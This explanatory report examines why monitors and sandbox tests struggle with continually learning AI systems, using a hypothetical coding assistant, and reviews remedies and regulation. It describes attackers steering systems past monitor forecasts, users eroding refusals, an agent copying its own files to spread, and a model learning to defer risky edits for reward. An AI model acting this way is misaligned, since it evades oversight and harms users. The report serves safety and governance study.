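A Hopfield network, a simple neural network that stores patterns as attractors, shows how a sandbox could miss one. Take eight units, each set to +1 or −1, and store two patterns. In pattern A all eight units are +1. In pattern B the first four are +1 and the last four are −1. The connection between units i and j has the weight

w(i,j) = A(i)A(j) + B(i)B(j),

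which is 2 within each group of four and 0 between the groups. Each unit in turn takes the sign of the weighted sum of the others, so it switches to the majority value of the other three units in its group.

The network settles in A whenever it starts with at most one −1 in each group. These 5 × 5 = 25 starts belong to A's basin, the set of starting states that lead to A. Evaluators could try all 25, see A every time and conclude that the network always ends there, but it reaches B if three of the last four units start at −1. The network also has two attractors that nobody stored, the reverses of A and B.

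A trajectory sandbox that starts every instance of CodeBot with an empty memory could make the same mistake. Its varied inputs make it more likely to push some instances into another basin, but the inputs that would do so may be rare. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that such basins might arise because stored notes can influence which notes a system retrieves and writes next, because a long context can keep a model behaving in one way, or because training can settle on any of many solutions.

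Chaos and multiple attractors can occur separately or together. Lorenz's simplified model of moving air is chaotic but, at its usual settings, has a single attractor. A Hopfield network has many attractors but is not chaotic. Chua's circuit, a small electronic circuit, can have both properties. If CodeBot resembled Lorenz's model, a long enough sandbox run could map the range of its behaviour, but a monitor could not forecast where in that range CodeBot would be after 100 sessions. If CodeBot resembled a Hopfield network, a monitor could be accurate in every basin found in the sandbox but useless in the others.

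### How users can steady or destabilise a system

Suppose CodeBot's refusal rate departs from normal by a small amount d, and CodeBot by itself would shrink this departure to 0.9d by the next session. If users respond to a more compliant CodeBot with riskier requests that add 0.2d, the departure becomes 1.1d and grows. Conversely, if CodeBot by itself would increase the departure to 1.1d but users' corrections remove 0.3d, it falls to 0.8d and fades. The sign of λ therefore depends on both CodeBot and its users.

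Even simple learners can behave chaotically when they react to each other. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Sato, Akiyama and Farmer in which two players learn rock-paper-scissors by playing more often the moves that have been scoring well. When one player uses more rock, the other shifts towards paper, which makes scissors more attractive to the first. Depending on how often they play each move at the start, their strategies can cycle regularly or change chaotically. A user and an assistant adapt to each other in far more complicated ways, although the user often wants to cooperate rather than win.

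Users can also make an attractor harder to leave by giving high ratings to the behaviour that CodeBot has settled into, since each rating strengthens that behaviour. Random variation can have the opposite effect, because an unusual reply or request may push CodeBot out of a weak attractor.

### What a finite number of runs can show

Evaluators can show that small differences can grow by finding one pair of nearly identical runs that diverge, and that another attractor exists by finding one run that settles somewhere new. But no finite number of runs can show that a system has no such sensitivity anywhere, or that it has no other attractors. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that the boundaries between basins can be fractal, with the basins so finely interwoven that two neighbouring starting points lead to different outcomes.

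A clean sandbox result still has some value. The 1% upper bound from 300 clean, independent trajectories holds under the simulated conditions because it requires no assumption about chaos or attractors. But it does not cover an attacker who looks for the exceptions.

Suppose that random noise flips each unit of the Hopfield network with a 1% chance, and that the network then has time to settle. Noise would move the network from A to B if it flipped at least three of the last four units together, and the chance of that is about four in a million. An attacker who can set those units succeeds on the first attempt. The network stays in B after the attacker leaves. Similarly, a harmful change in an AI system could outlast the messages that caused it.

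Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that an attacker could drive a system into states where the monitor's forecasts fail. Chaos creates this opportunity, but it also makes it hard for the attacker to plan 100 sessions ahead. However, an attacker who reads each reply doesn't need a long forecast, because they can adjust as the conversation proceeds.

### Measured divergence in language models

The clearest measurements of chaos come from *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026). A model normally chooses a single token and reads it back, but Jones replaced that token with a weighted average of all possible next tokens. The state then varies smoothly, which makes the Lyapunov exponent much easier to calculate. Depending on the temperature (a setting that controls how evenly the model spreads probability over tokens) and on a push to the model's internal activity,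 the loop either repeated a short text or wandered chaotically. Jones found chaos in models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights.

Jones also tested the horizon formula by running each loop twice and changing only how the processor grouped its calculations, which produces tiny rounding differences. In the smallest model, the two runs moved more than 1% apart for 190 of 192 chaotic loops, usually close to the step that the formula predicts (median ratio 0.91). For 182 of 192 repeating loops, the runs stayed within 1% of each other for all 1,500 steps.

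These loops keep a fixed prompt and feed back only the latest averaged token, so their exponents do not apply to ordinary conversation. In ordinary text, errors may grow in jumps. *Chaos in reason* (2026) compared pairs of reasoning runs with slightly different internal states. These states became more alike while both runs produced the same tokens, but the runs separated quickly once a token differed. The discreteness of tokens prevented a robust estimate of an overall exponent. A single value of λ might badly describe a system whose errors grow in jumps.

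The evidence closest to a practical decision comes from committees of AI agents. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had five agents debate three policy options for 20 rounds. On hardware the researchers controlled, exact reruns gave identical results. The researchers also wrote 20 versions of each of 12 scenarios, changing the wording or layout but not the meaning. In nearly every scenario, the committees' average preferences moved apart over the rounds, and the final recommendation often changed. Agents that judged the scenario once, without debating, were often less sensitive to the wording, so the debate seems to have magnified the differences.

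Shimao and colleagues also reran unchanged scenarios through commercial services. They estimated a growth rate from the slope of the logarithm of the distance between runs. In one scenario the rate ranged from 0.022 to 0.095 per round across four kinds of committee, so the distance grew 1.5- to 5-fold from round 3 to round 20. But the services add random variation in every round, which alone would spread the runs apart. If the preferences wandered at random, the distance would grow with the square root of time, and the same calculation would give a slope of about 0.05. Three of the four measured rates are about that size or smaller. Shimao and colleagues accept that these reruns are weaker evidence of amplification than the controlled test, and they do not claim to have proved chaos.

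Shortening the agents' memory of earlier arguments reduced the growth rate in all four scenarios where the researchers tried it. This is good evidence that reusing old material contributes to divergence, and a system with lasting memory reuses far more of it.

A test that only repeats a run can miss the effects of small changes. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) stresses that an exact replay shows reproducibility, not stability after a small change. It also cautions that a change in the discussion need not change the decision, and it does not estimate how often discussions branch in this way in deployed systems.

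Even a long run can lead to the wrong classification. Of 384 loops that Jones had labelled chaotic, 65 later settled into repeating text, the slowest after 97,500 steps. A mathematical proof can sometimes give an answer when runs cannot, but the result may be impractical. Jones proved that above a certain temperature the loop's behaviour eventually stops depending on its starting point, so it cannot be chaotic there. For the smallest model, that threshold is over 1,000 times the highest temperature at which the loop was chaotic without a push.

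### Measured attractors in conversations

Anthropic described a "spiritual bliss" attractor in its system card for Claude Opus 4. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, over 90% of conversations between two copies of the model moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. *The Claude Bliss Attractor* proposes that a slight bias accumulates when each copy returns a stronger version of what it has just read and nothing from outside interrupts them. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba also reached the last phases of this progression in the first half of the dialogue and stayed there.

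Models also differ in how their conversations develop. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* reports that two copies of GPT-5.2, left to talk freely, tended to start designing and building things. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* describes a more systematic test in which copies of the same model debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. The researchers converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and removed the effect of the topic. By this measure, conversations by different models started close together but ended in separate regions. The pattern held when the researchers removed the assigned sides and when they repeated some debates with new random seeds.

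Separate endings are weaker evidence of attractors than they appear, because a model with a distinctive style could produce them without being drawn toward any particular state. A better test would push a conversation away from its usual ending and see whether it returns. *Mapping LLM attractor states* suggests this kind of test when it describes attractors as patterns that resist disturbance only up to a point.

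A sandbox is more useful when a model has one typical region than when it has several. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of Anthropic's later tests, covers 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model, with varied opening instructions. Claude Opus 4.1 reached the bliss state in 32% of its conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended in exchanges of single emojis 66% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview ended in circular talk about being unable to stop 55% of the time. The bliss ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards, so the attractors found in one version may not apply to the next. An ending that occurs 1% of the time would also have a 13% chance of being missed in 200 conversations.

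Jones found a closer parallel to the Hopfield example. In one region of settings, a search from several starting points found two families of repeating text that were both possible at 9,675 of 49,152 settings. The usual test always began from the same state, so it could show only one of them at each setting. With the same model and settings, one loop repeated "is it" and another repeated "The existence".

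Repetition can also make an attractor deeper. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) studied loops in the small, older models GPT-2 and Pythia. If g is the gap between the model's scores for the repeated token and for the best alternative, the odds of choosing the alternative are e^(−g/τ), where τ is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 5 gives odds of about 1 in 150, and a gap of 8 gives about 1 in 3,000. The gap widened as the loop continued, then levelled off, so leaving became harder but never impossible. Farid notes that the comparison with physical attractors is loose, because only the recent text repeats while the context keeps growing, so the model never returns to an earlier state.

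Most of these conversations had no human participant and no real work to do. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the task affects what happens when a model repeatedly transforms its own output. With one kind of instruction, the text converged on a small region of meanings, while with another it kept wandering and formed no lasting cluster. A programmer who brings CodeBot a new bug every morning may therefore keep it from settling into the patterns seen when models talk to themselves. None of these experiments tested memory across sessions or weights that change with use, so they show that language models can have attractors, but not that a learning product will settle into a harmful one.

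### Whether the behavioural profile is easier to forecast

A system's behavioural profile might be predictable even when its exact state is not, since different states can share a profile. Similarly, we can't predict the weather a month ahead, but we can be confident that July in London will be warmer than January.

A simple chaotic rule shows how this can work. Let x be a number between 0 and 1 that represents CodeBot's state. Each session doubles x and drops the whole-number part, and CodeBot is careless whenever x is below 0.1. An error of 0.001 in x grows past 0.1 within seven sessions, so nobody could forecast whether CodeBot will be careless in session 50. But from almost any starting value, CodeBot will be careless in 10% of sessions in the long run.

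Some of the experiments support this reply. When Jones changed the grouping of calculations for three reasoning models that chose tokens in the normal way, 10% to 22% of their answers to school maths problems changed. But none of the 477 answers that the models finished within the length limit in both runs changed. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026), groups of agents settled within the range of their estimated underlying beliefs, so a forecaster who knew those beliefs could at least exclude some outcomes.

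Predictions about conversations between different models are less precise. In the debates, GPT-4.1 nano moved an average of 67% of the way towards its partner's usual ending and Claude Haiku moved 27%, so knowing the partner helps with prediction. But the models also moved sideways by 73% to 89% of the distance between the two usual endings, which the partner's usual ending does not explain. Shimao and colleagues' committees are a stronger counterexample, because a change of wording could reverse even an outcome as coarse as the final decision.

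Even when the reply is correct, it helps a sandbox more than a monitor, because a monitor has to find the particular instances that will go wrong, and that takes the equivalent of a weather forecast. If the system has several attractors, even the long-run share of instances that go wrong may depend on which basins they start in.

Random variation can eventually move every instance between all the basins, so that the long-run statistics no longer depend on the starting point. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge this but note that this result does not apply to a finite period. Suppose a safe instance has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming unsafe in each session, and an unsafe one has the same chance of recovering. In the long run, half of all instances are unsafe, but after 200 sessions from a safe start, only about 2% are. Using the long-run figure for those 200 sessions would overstate the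 danger about 25 times after a safe start and understate it by about half after an unsafe one. A system whose memory keeps growing might never reach a steady long-run pattern.

A sudden change can still be predictable. Jones found settings at which a repeating loop of text vanished abruptly, although just beyond them the text still almost repeated for a while. Before running the final tests, Jones used the model's internal derivatives to forecast how long this near-repetition would last, and 42 of 48 forecasts were correct to within one cycle of the loop. In persona experiments, Bigelow and colleagues likewise found a smooth curve underlying an apparently sudden shift in answers. Both kinds of forecast require access to the model's internals or probabilities, and the forecaster has to know which change to look for.

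### Whether every general-purpose learner has these obstacles

Pacchiardi and colleagues say that there may be no general-purpose learning system that can avoid chaos and multiple attractors, but that nobody can tell without testing real systems.

Existing evidence suggests that chaos is not inevitable. In Jones's experiments, the same model could be chaotic at one temperature and settle into a loop at another, and Shimao and colleagues' committees diverged more slowly when they had a shorter memory. Whether a product is chaotic probably depends on its settings, memory and users, and developers control at least the first two. Developers could also choose contractive updates, which make differences shrink.

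Multiple attractors are harder to avoid, because a system that remembers anything for long needs more than one lasting state. In Hopfield's network, the attractors are the memories. If CodeBot is to remember that one user prefers Python and another prefers Rust, their two instances must stay different, and an update rule that erased every such difference would also erase what CodeBot had learned. The two instances can still have the same refusal rate. A general-purpose learner will almost certainly have many lasting states, and evaluators need to find out whether those states also differ in safety.

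## Limiting change so that tests and forecasts stay valid

Developers can make a learning system easier to forecast by restricting how it learns. If one update rule makes CodeBot's behaviour chaotic, another may not. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore ask developers to look for and prefer learning methods that avoid the obstacles to forecasting. Regulators can also limit change by approving certain changes before release and requiring a new review for any others. Both approaches restrict some of the learning that makes these systems useful.

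### Updates that shrink differences

An update rule is contractive if any two states that receive the same inputs move closer together by at least a fixed factor. For two states z and z′ of CodeBot and a number c below 1, this means that

|U(z) − U(z′)| ≤ c |z − z′|,

where U is the update and the bars measure distance. After n updates, the gap is at most cⁿ times its original size. With c = 0.9, 50 updates shrink it to 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%. Such a system cannot be chaotic, and it cannot settle into different attractors when its inputs are the same.

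Contraction also limits the harm from wrong guesses about what users will do. If each wrong guess shifts the forecast state by at most e, the total error never exceeds

e(1 + c + c² + …) = e / (1 − c).

With c = 0.9, that is ten times the largest single error, however far ahead the monitor looks.

Limiting change also makes the system forget. Suppose a user tells one copy of CodeBot, but not a second, that her company has banned a certain library. If both copies then receive the same 50 inputs, the difference between them, which is the first copy's memory of the ban, shrinks to 0.5% of its original size.

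A value of c closer to 1 preserves memories longer but allows larger forecast errors. The last column of the table assumes each wrong guess shifts the state by 0.001.

| c | Updates until an experience loses half its effect | Updates until 1% of its effect remains | Largest total forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 44 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 69 | about 460 | 0.1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | about 4,600 | 1 |

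Experiences that keep recurring do survive. Suppose CodeBot's willingness to drop a refusal follows the contractive rule

new value = 0.9 × old value + 0.1x,

where x is 1 if a user talks it out of a refusal in that session and 0 otherwise. If this happens in every session, the value climbs from 0 to 0.88 after 20 sessions. CodeBot has still become unsafe, although a monitor could have forecast it. The rule does help after an attacker leaves, because half of the attacker's influence disappears within seven ordinary sessions.

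Ideally, only the parts of CodeBot's state that control refusals would contract, while facts about libraries would last. Nobody knows how to separate them neatly, and a saved fact, such as that a user works in security, can change what CodeBot refuses.

Pacchiardi and colleagues take contraction theory from a 1998 paper on non-linear systems in general, and they give no example of an assistant built this way. The nearest evidence comes from Shimao and colleagues, whose committees of agents diverged more slowly when they had a shorter memory. A chat assistant that forgets everything between sessions is an extreme case, since it starts each one in the same state.

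Pacchiardi and colleagues also discuss systems that choose their own experiences. A system that seeks novelty is more sensitive to small differences, but it reaches states that evaluators might otherwise never see. One that avoids surprise is steadier but may settle into an attractor that is hard to leave. If evaluators turned novelty-seeking on in the sandbox and off in the product, they would find more states but could not tell how often the product would reach them.

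### Gates, pauses and rollback

Gated adaptation stops a system from learning past the point where a monitor can forecast its behaviour. In the earlier example, forecasts of CodeBot's refusal rate were useful for about 46 sessions. Its developer could let each instance learn for 40 sessions, then block further learning until the instance passes a test. The monitor could then use the test result as a new starting point for forecasting the next 40 sessions.

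If each session contains 20 requests and the test has 1,000 items, the developer would run 1,000 test items for every 800 real requests, or 1.25 per request. This is far fewer than the 50 per request in the earlier example of daily re-testing, but it could still more than double the cost of running the product. CodeBot would also stop learning whenever it was waiting for a test or had failed one, and the gate would not stop an attacker who needs only 12 messages.

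Cursor already uses a simple gate for Composer, requiring each new version to pass tests before users receive it. But Composer is a single shared model, so this does not show how well gates would work for a million private models.

A gate can also screen individual experiences. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests holding back a weight update until a monitor has approved the output that produced it. According to the essay, this should reduce capability only slightly, though it reports no experiment. Such a gate would have prevented the customer-service agent's refund habit only if the monitor had recognised the first refund as unjustified. Harmful material is also harder to detect when an attacker supplies it one item at a time than when a filter can examine a whole fine-tuning dataset.

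Pacchiardi and colleagues also propose circuit-breakers, which pause learning or return the system to an earlier state when a monitor detects trouble. Pausing preserves what the user has taught CodeBot but leaves any bad lesson in place, while a rollback removes the bad lesson along with everything useful CodeBot learned after the saved state.

An operator needs some idea of when a problem began to choose how far to go back. The refund agent's logs show that its habit began between rounds 50 and 60, so an operator could have restored round 50 and lost at most ten rounds of learning. The models whose safety declined over 200 steps of weight training had no obvious point to restore.

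Rollback also requires saved states. One megabyte of text for each of a million users takes up one terabyte. A full copy of a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, so a copy for each of the million users would take up 200,000 terabytes. Developers would probably save only the changes, but according to the essay, keeping many snapshots could still become too expensive, especially for agents with large memories.

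Even a perfect rollback restores only the system. It cannot recall an email that an agent has sent or remove a note that other agents have copied from a shared store. It also does not change the user, so if ordinary use led CodeBot to develop its bad habit, the same user may cause it again.

### Readable memory

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes learning as much less dangerous when updates are bounded and readable, both of which are matters of degree. Bounds limit how far the system can move from the version developers tested, and readable updates let people or other AI models see what it has learned.

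If the notes CodeBot saves are readable, a filter can check them as well as what users showed CodeBot. A monitor can also read the notes, along with the model's reasoning and actions. If an instance drifts too far, its operator can restore the exact tested version by removing the notes, provided nothing else has changed.

Text has its clearest advantage over weights when an operator wants to remove a single lesson. Barez, in his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares deleting a document to fixing a reference and changing weights to brain surgery. An operator can restore old weights from a snapshot, but this removes every lesson learned since then. To remove only one, the operator could return to the snapshot and repeat the later training without the data that produced it. That requires a record of all the data and enough computing power to train again, and the later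 data may still reflect the bad lesson.

Text needs some record-keeping too, because agents copy old notes into new summaries. *RADE* recommends treating memory as a governed store, with rules for what the system may write, who may retrieve it, how long it lasts and how to delete it. It also recommends recording where each memory came from. If a bad note has contributed to three summaries, the operator could use this record to find and correct all three.

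*RADE* suggests putting new information into this kind of memory first, watching how the system uses it, and moving only stable patterns into the weights. Weight updates would then be rarer, and the developer could run regression tests before each one. CodeBot might store facts about a new library in memory today and add them to its weights a month later. The proposal is conceptual and has not been tested in experiments. It would suit designs like Google's "sleep" method, where developers could run tests at each scheduled update.

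Lessons stored as readable text are less secure in one respect, because anyone who can read a file can usually copy it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a scenario in which an agent spreads by copying the files that define its personality and starting new agents with them. An agent whose lessons were in its weights would have to steal the weights to spread this way, and they are much larger and usually better protected. The essay still describes opaque memories shared among many agents as the greater danger. An operator can reduce the risk from text by restricting which files an agent may copy and where it may send them.

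Keeping a system's memory as text may also limit what it can learn. The essay cites Steven Byrnes, who argues that an AI could not invent whole new fields of knowledge while keeping all its discoveries in its context window, and would need to change its weights. Another writer's view, which the essay calls plausible, is that readable methods will be enough to automate most office jobs. If both are right, an office assistant would lose little capability by having readable memory, and the pressure to use opaque learning methods would come mainly from research.

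Unlike contractive updates, readable memory is already widely used. But reading the notes is not a sufficient check, because Zhao and colleagues' agents carried out more of the harmful requests when they had notes, even though each note looked harmless on its own.

### Protected parts, logs and drift bounds

Barez suggests separating a system into stable parts that hold its safety behaviour and plastic parts that learn. If this worked, CodeBot could learn a team's coding style without weakening its refusals. In current models, the same weights hold safety behaviour and change during learning. An older method, elastic weight consolidation, makes it harder for training to change weights that mattered for earlier tasks, but *RADE* leaves open whether the method suits modern language models.

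Freezing an agent's weights is not enough to preserve its refusals. The coding agent studied by Shao and colleagues refused far fewer harmful requests after it collected strategies, although its weights never changed. A separate safety filter that never learns would be harder for users to influence, but it could become less accurate as the system around it changed. User feedback also could not correct mistakes in the fixed part, so if that part made CodeBot refuse too many legitimate security questions, CodeBot would keep refusing them.

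Developers could also repair the safety training regularly instead of isolating it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a scenario in which a developer gives a model a small amount of character training, which reinforces the intended values and manner, before each daily release. This may not be enough, since Shao and colleagues found that a short round of safety training did not fully repair their self-trained model.

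Barez also proposes detailed logs of what a model learns in use. After an accident, investigators could use them to judge whether the original training or later learning was responsible. Logs leave the system free to learn, but they hold a lot of private information and do not prevent accidents by themselves. They are also less informative about learning stored in weights than about learning stored as text, because a log can show which conversations produced a weight update without showing what the model learned from them.

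Barez also proposes a drift bound, a limit on how far a deployed system may move from its tested state before it has to be tested again. Measuring this drift by changes in behaviour is more reliable than measuring the distance between the old and new weights, because a small change in weights can have a large effect on behaviour. However, measuring behaviour requires running at least a short test.

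The result of that test depends heavily on which requests it includes. Suppose the bound allows CodeBot's outcomes to differ from the released version's on 2% of requests, and 1% of the requests in the test ask for malware. CodeBot could begin complying with every malware request and stay within the bound. It might also exceed the bound by learning a new library and answering 3% of ordinary questions better. A useful bound would set a separate, stricter limit for malware and a looser one for ordinary programming. *RADE* similarly sets a maximum probability for each severe harm, and no gain in usefulness can justify exceeding it.

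Barez writes that none of these measures is fully developed. Nobody has shown how large a drift bound can be before an old safety test stops being informative, and the answer probably differs between behaviours.

### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves some changes to AI products before they happen. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, US regulators evaluate a medical device at one point in time and assume it will stay largely the same. A manufacturer generally has to make another submission to change the device, which is a poor fit for software that improves with new data.

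The FDA introduced the idea of a predetermined change control plan in 2019, and Congress later gave it a legal basis. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the changes listed in the plan without another submission. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and replaces a December 2024 version.

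FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers about the earlier version, explains the plan's three parts:

- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for making and testing each change, with pass marks set in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together.

The protocol has to cover how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and release the update. The FDA recommends a table that links each planned change to the relevant parts of the protocol, so that every change has a test.

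In the agency's example, a device highlights possible cancers in images of tissue. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to work faster, as long as its sensitivity (the share of cancers it finds) and its specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly leaves alone) do not fall below set levels. The manufacturer retrains the model on new images, makes it 20% faster and shows that its accuracy is statistically equivalent to the original's, so it can release this version without asking the FDA again. But the manufacturer must make a new submission to use the device with a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan did not include that change.

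A listed change also needs a new review if the manufacturer departs from the approved protocol or the new version misses its pass mark, unless the change is too minor to require one. The manufacturer therefore cannot switch to an easier test after seeing the results.

The FDA's guidance covers devices that learn automatically, and changes that apply either to one location or everywhere. The FDA considers automatic changes more complex and suggests limiting how far they may go. It also advises manufacturers to list only a limited number of specific changes that they can verify. Every change must keep the device within its intended use.

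There is little evidence yet on how well this works for devices that learn by themselves. When the first final guidance appeared in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices then on the market were "locked", meaning that their algorithms could not adapt. The plans are optional, and *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices do not use them. The research letter covered in that article calls this a missed opportunity to improve the devices.

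Vokinger and colleagues, whom Pacchiardi and colleagues cite, recommend monitoring adaptive medical devices after approval and running standard tests while the devices learn. This approach is practical for a device with one job and a known set of correct answers. It also addresses a weakness of advance approval, since a device can pass every planned test and still be used on patients unlike those in the test data.

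### Why an assistant with private memories fits such a plan badly

CodeBot's developer would have trouble writing a plan like the one for the imaging device.

| What the plan needs | Imaging device | CodeBot with private memories |
|---|---|---|
| A specific list of changes | Faster detection of possible cancers | Whatever each user happens to teach it |
| A test with a pass mark | Sensitivity and specificity | No agreed way to score how it treats a user who claims to test security |
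| A comparison with the original | One new version | A million different memories |
| A fixed intended use | Highlighting possible cancers in images | Almost any programming task |

Assessing combined effects would be even harder. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider how each change affects the others. A team of engineers could examine the 10 pairs formed by five planned changes, but an assistant with 200 saved notes has 19,900 pairs for just one user. Zhao and colleagues found that combinations matter, as their agents became less safe when they retrieved more harmless memories at once.

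The FDA also applies its guidance to generative AI in medical devices, but it offers no specific recommendations for such AI and asks manufacturers to discuss their plans with the agency first. A medical chatbot would at least have an intended use that limits how it may change, which CodeBot lacks.

A plan might work better if it listed the kinds of things CodeBot may learn. For example, it could allow notes about coding style and project files, and forbid notes about when to believe a user's reasons for a risky request. The developer would then test in a sandbox whether months of permitted notes weaken refusals. The plan could also require CodeBot to stop learning after the longest period the sandbox covered. Users would lose some personalisation, since CodeBot could not remember that someone works as a security tester.

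A shared model is much easier to fit into a plan. Cursor could list the kinds of improvement it expects from Composer's training, set a pass mark for each and compare every update with an approved version. The plan would also have to cover changes to the reward, because Composer learned to put off risky edits when its reward favoured doing so.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act deals directly with systems that keep learning, but mainly those it classes as "high-risk". This category includes AI used in hiring or credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. It would not usually include a general coding assistant.

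Under Article 15(4) of the Act, if a high-risk system continues to learn after release, its provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, suppose a hiring tool learns only from the people it shortlists. If it wrongly rejects applicants from one university, it gets no data on how well they would have worked, so nothing corrects the mistake. To find such mistakes, the provider might have people review a random sample of rejected applicants.

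Article 43(4) resembles the American change plan. A high-risk system must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, and the provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". For a system that keeps learning, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The hiring tool could therefore adjust its scores within documented limits, but it would probably need a new assessment if it learned to rank people for promotion.

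The exemption depends on describing changes in advance, so it has the same weakness as the American plans when learning is open-ended. A provider might try to get around this by writing a description broad enough to cover almost anything CodeBot could learn, but an assessor could learn very little from it about whether the later system is safe. For many high-risk uses, the provider also carries out the assessment itself, whereas the FDA reviews and authorises each American plan.

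Article 72 adds monitoring after release. According to a legal article on Mondaq, providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime to check that it still complies. This could reveal drift that nobody predicted, but providers do not have to forecast how the system will change. Much about how these duties will apply in practice is still uncertain, according to the same Mondaq article.

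None of these duties has taken practical effect yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. No enforcement cases therefore show how precisely a provider must describe future learning.

### Who would pay for the limits

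*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* argues that rules based on testing a model before release become less effective when its abilities can grow afterwards. It suggests monitoring after release as one response to continual learning, but notes that much depends on how developers implement it. More generally, it recommends adding rules for the systems that companies build on a model, the organisations that provide them, the delegation of tasks to AI agents, and the cloud services that run them.

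These proposals would spread the work well beyond the original developer. A company that adds a memory to someone else's model might have to test the combination, and a cloud provider might have to check what its customers run. According to the paper, the proposals face practical, legal and technical barriers, some of which may be insurmountable.

Barez wants regulators to replace a single approval with continuous certification, with a live view of the model's behaviour. He also wants evaluators to report how long their results should remain valid. A safety report on CodeBot might cover its first 40 sessions and require a new test before the 41st. Regulators would need more staff and continuing access to the system, and users would have to accept more monitoring of their assistants.

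Some burdens are easy to overlook because they fall on people other than the operator. *RADE* points out that when a system declines a task, the work passes to the user, and when it refers a case to a person, the work passes to a reviewer with limited attention. Similarly, when a gate stops CodeBot from learning, its users must again explain their projects in each session. *RADE* argues that because the operator benefits from loose limits and low estimates of harm, it should not set them alone, and should at least publish them with reasons.

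An operator's own interests may not favour a safer design. Suppose restricting CodeBot's memory costs the developer $2 per user each year in lost sales, and prevents one serious accident a year for every 10,000 users. If an accident causes $50,000 of damage in total, the restriction prevents

$50,000 / 10,000 = $5

of damage per user, so it is worth having. But if the developer pays only $5,000 of the damage from each accident, it saves 50 cents per user and loses $2. It would gain from the restriction only if it had to pay more than $20,000 per accident.

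Liability rules could raise the developer's share, and insurance could turn that share into a regular payment. According to the Mondaq article, insurers may offer worse terms, or no cover, to companies that do not monitor their AI systems. They might ask for evidence that a company can detect drift, control updates and roll them back. The article also warns that insurers will have to judge how well a company monitors its systems, as well as whether it does. A company could satisfy a simple checklist by installing a drift detector, even if it ignored the alarms.

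Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that their design recommendations are voluntary. They expect market pressure and concern for reputation to persuade some developers but not all, and they leave the link to regulation for future work. Most medical device manufacturers have not adopted change plans, even though these plans reduce the number of submissions they must make to the FDA, which is a reason for caution about relying on voluntary adoption.

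Competition could push developers towards less predictable designs. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that once continual learning is widespread, someone will openly release agents with no limit on how far they can change. If those agents are much more capable, companies that prefer bounded and readable updates may feel pressure to do the same.

The essay suggests that without that pressure, companies may keep their least restricted systems for internal use and a few trusted partners. They would release fixed snapshots to everyone else, as often as they could test them. Ordinary users would then get the same version that was tested. The system that kept changing would be used inside the company, where rules that apply only to released products would not cover it.
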